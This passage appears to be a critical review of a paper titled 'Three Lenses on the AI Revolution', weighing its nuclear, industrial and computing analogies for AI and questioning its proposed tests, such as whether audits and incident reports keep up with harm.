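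Fujimoto and Benz also give the best argument against their own choice of a nuclear comparison. Among the alternative views near the end, they discuss the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They blame the large number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the overlap with peaceful uses in most biological research. All three apply to AI, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify, so a reader who stopped after the nuclear history would be more hopeful than they are.

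*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* uses nuclear technology to illustrate the risks of AI, the Industrial Revolution to illustrate the transformation of work, and personal computers, the internet and smartphones to illustrate continuity. It argues that the public soon got to use each of these last three technologies while a few companies controlled production, and that open-source software somewhat limited those companies' power. The paper asks where AI is on both the ordinary and the catastrophic path, rather than which path it is on.

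This division is sensible, because evidence about wages in 1830 has no bearing on pathogens. The paper calls its lenses complementary, but they sometimes support opposite policies. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that is excellent at biology. The nuclear lens supports export controls on sensitive capabilities, while the continuity lens supports investment in open models so that a few companies don't control everything. The paper reserves its strictest measures for extreme applications, but this doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because a school laboratory and a terrorist may use the same weights.

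Having three lenses also creates a danger that one will fit whatever happens. To guard against this, the paper proposes five tests for whether AI has left the ordinary path. One is whether simple trends still predict how well models perform. Another is whether shortages of chips, energy and data still hold AI back. A third is whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, or whether harm grows faster than oversight.

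These do answer the fifth question, but the third test has no threshold. After the summer of 2026, one person could cite tens of thousands of strange episodes as proof that oversight was failing, while another could say that companies were finding and investigating them, as they should. Before the test could settle their disagreement, they would have to agree on a number, such as how many serious incidents to expect each year per million agent tasks.

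How many comparisons a reader needs also depends on the claim. A reader asking whether inspectors could enforce a treaty on military AI needs to consider at least the nuclear treaties that inspectors could check and the biological weapons treaty that they couldn't. A comparison with the steam engine isn't needed for that question.
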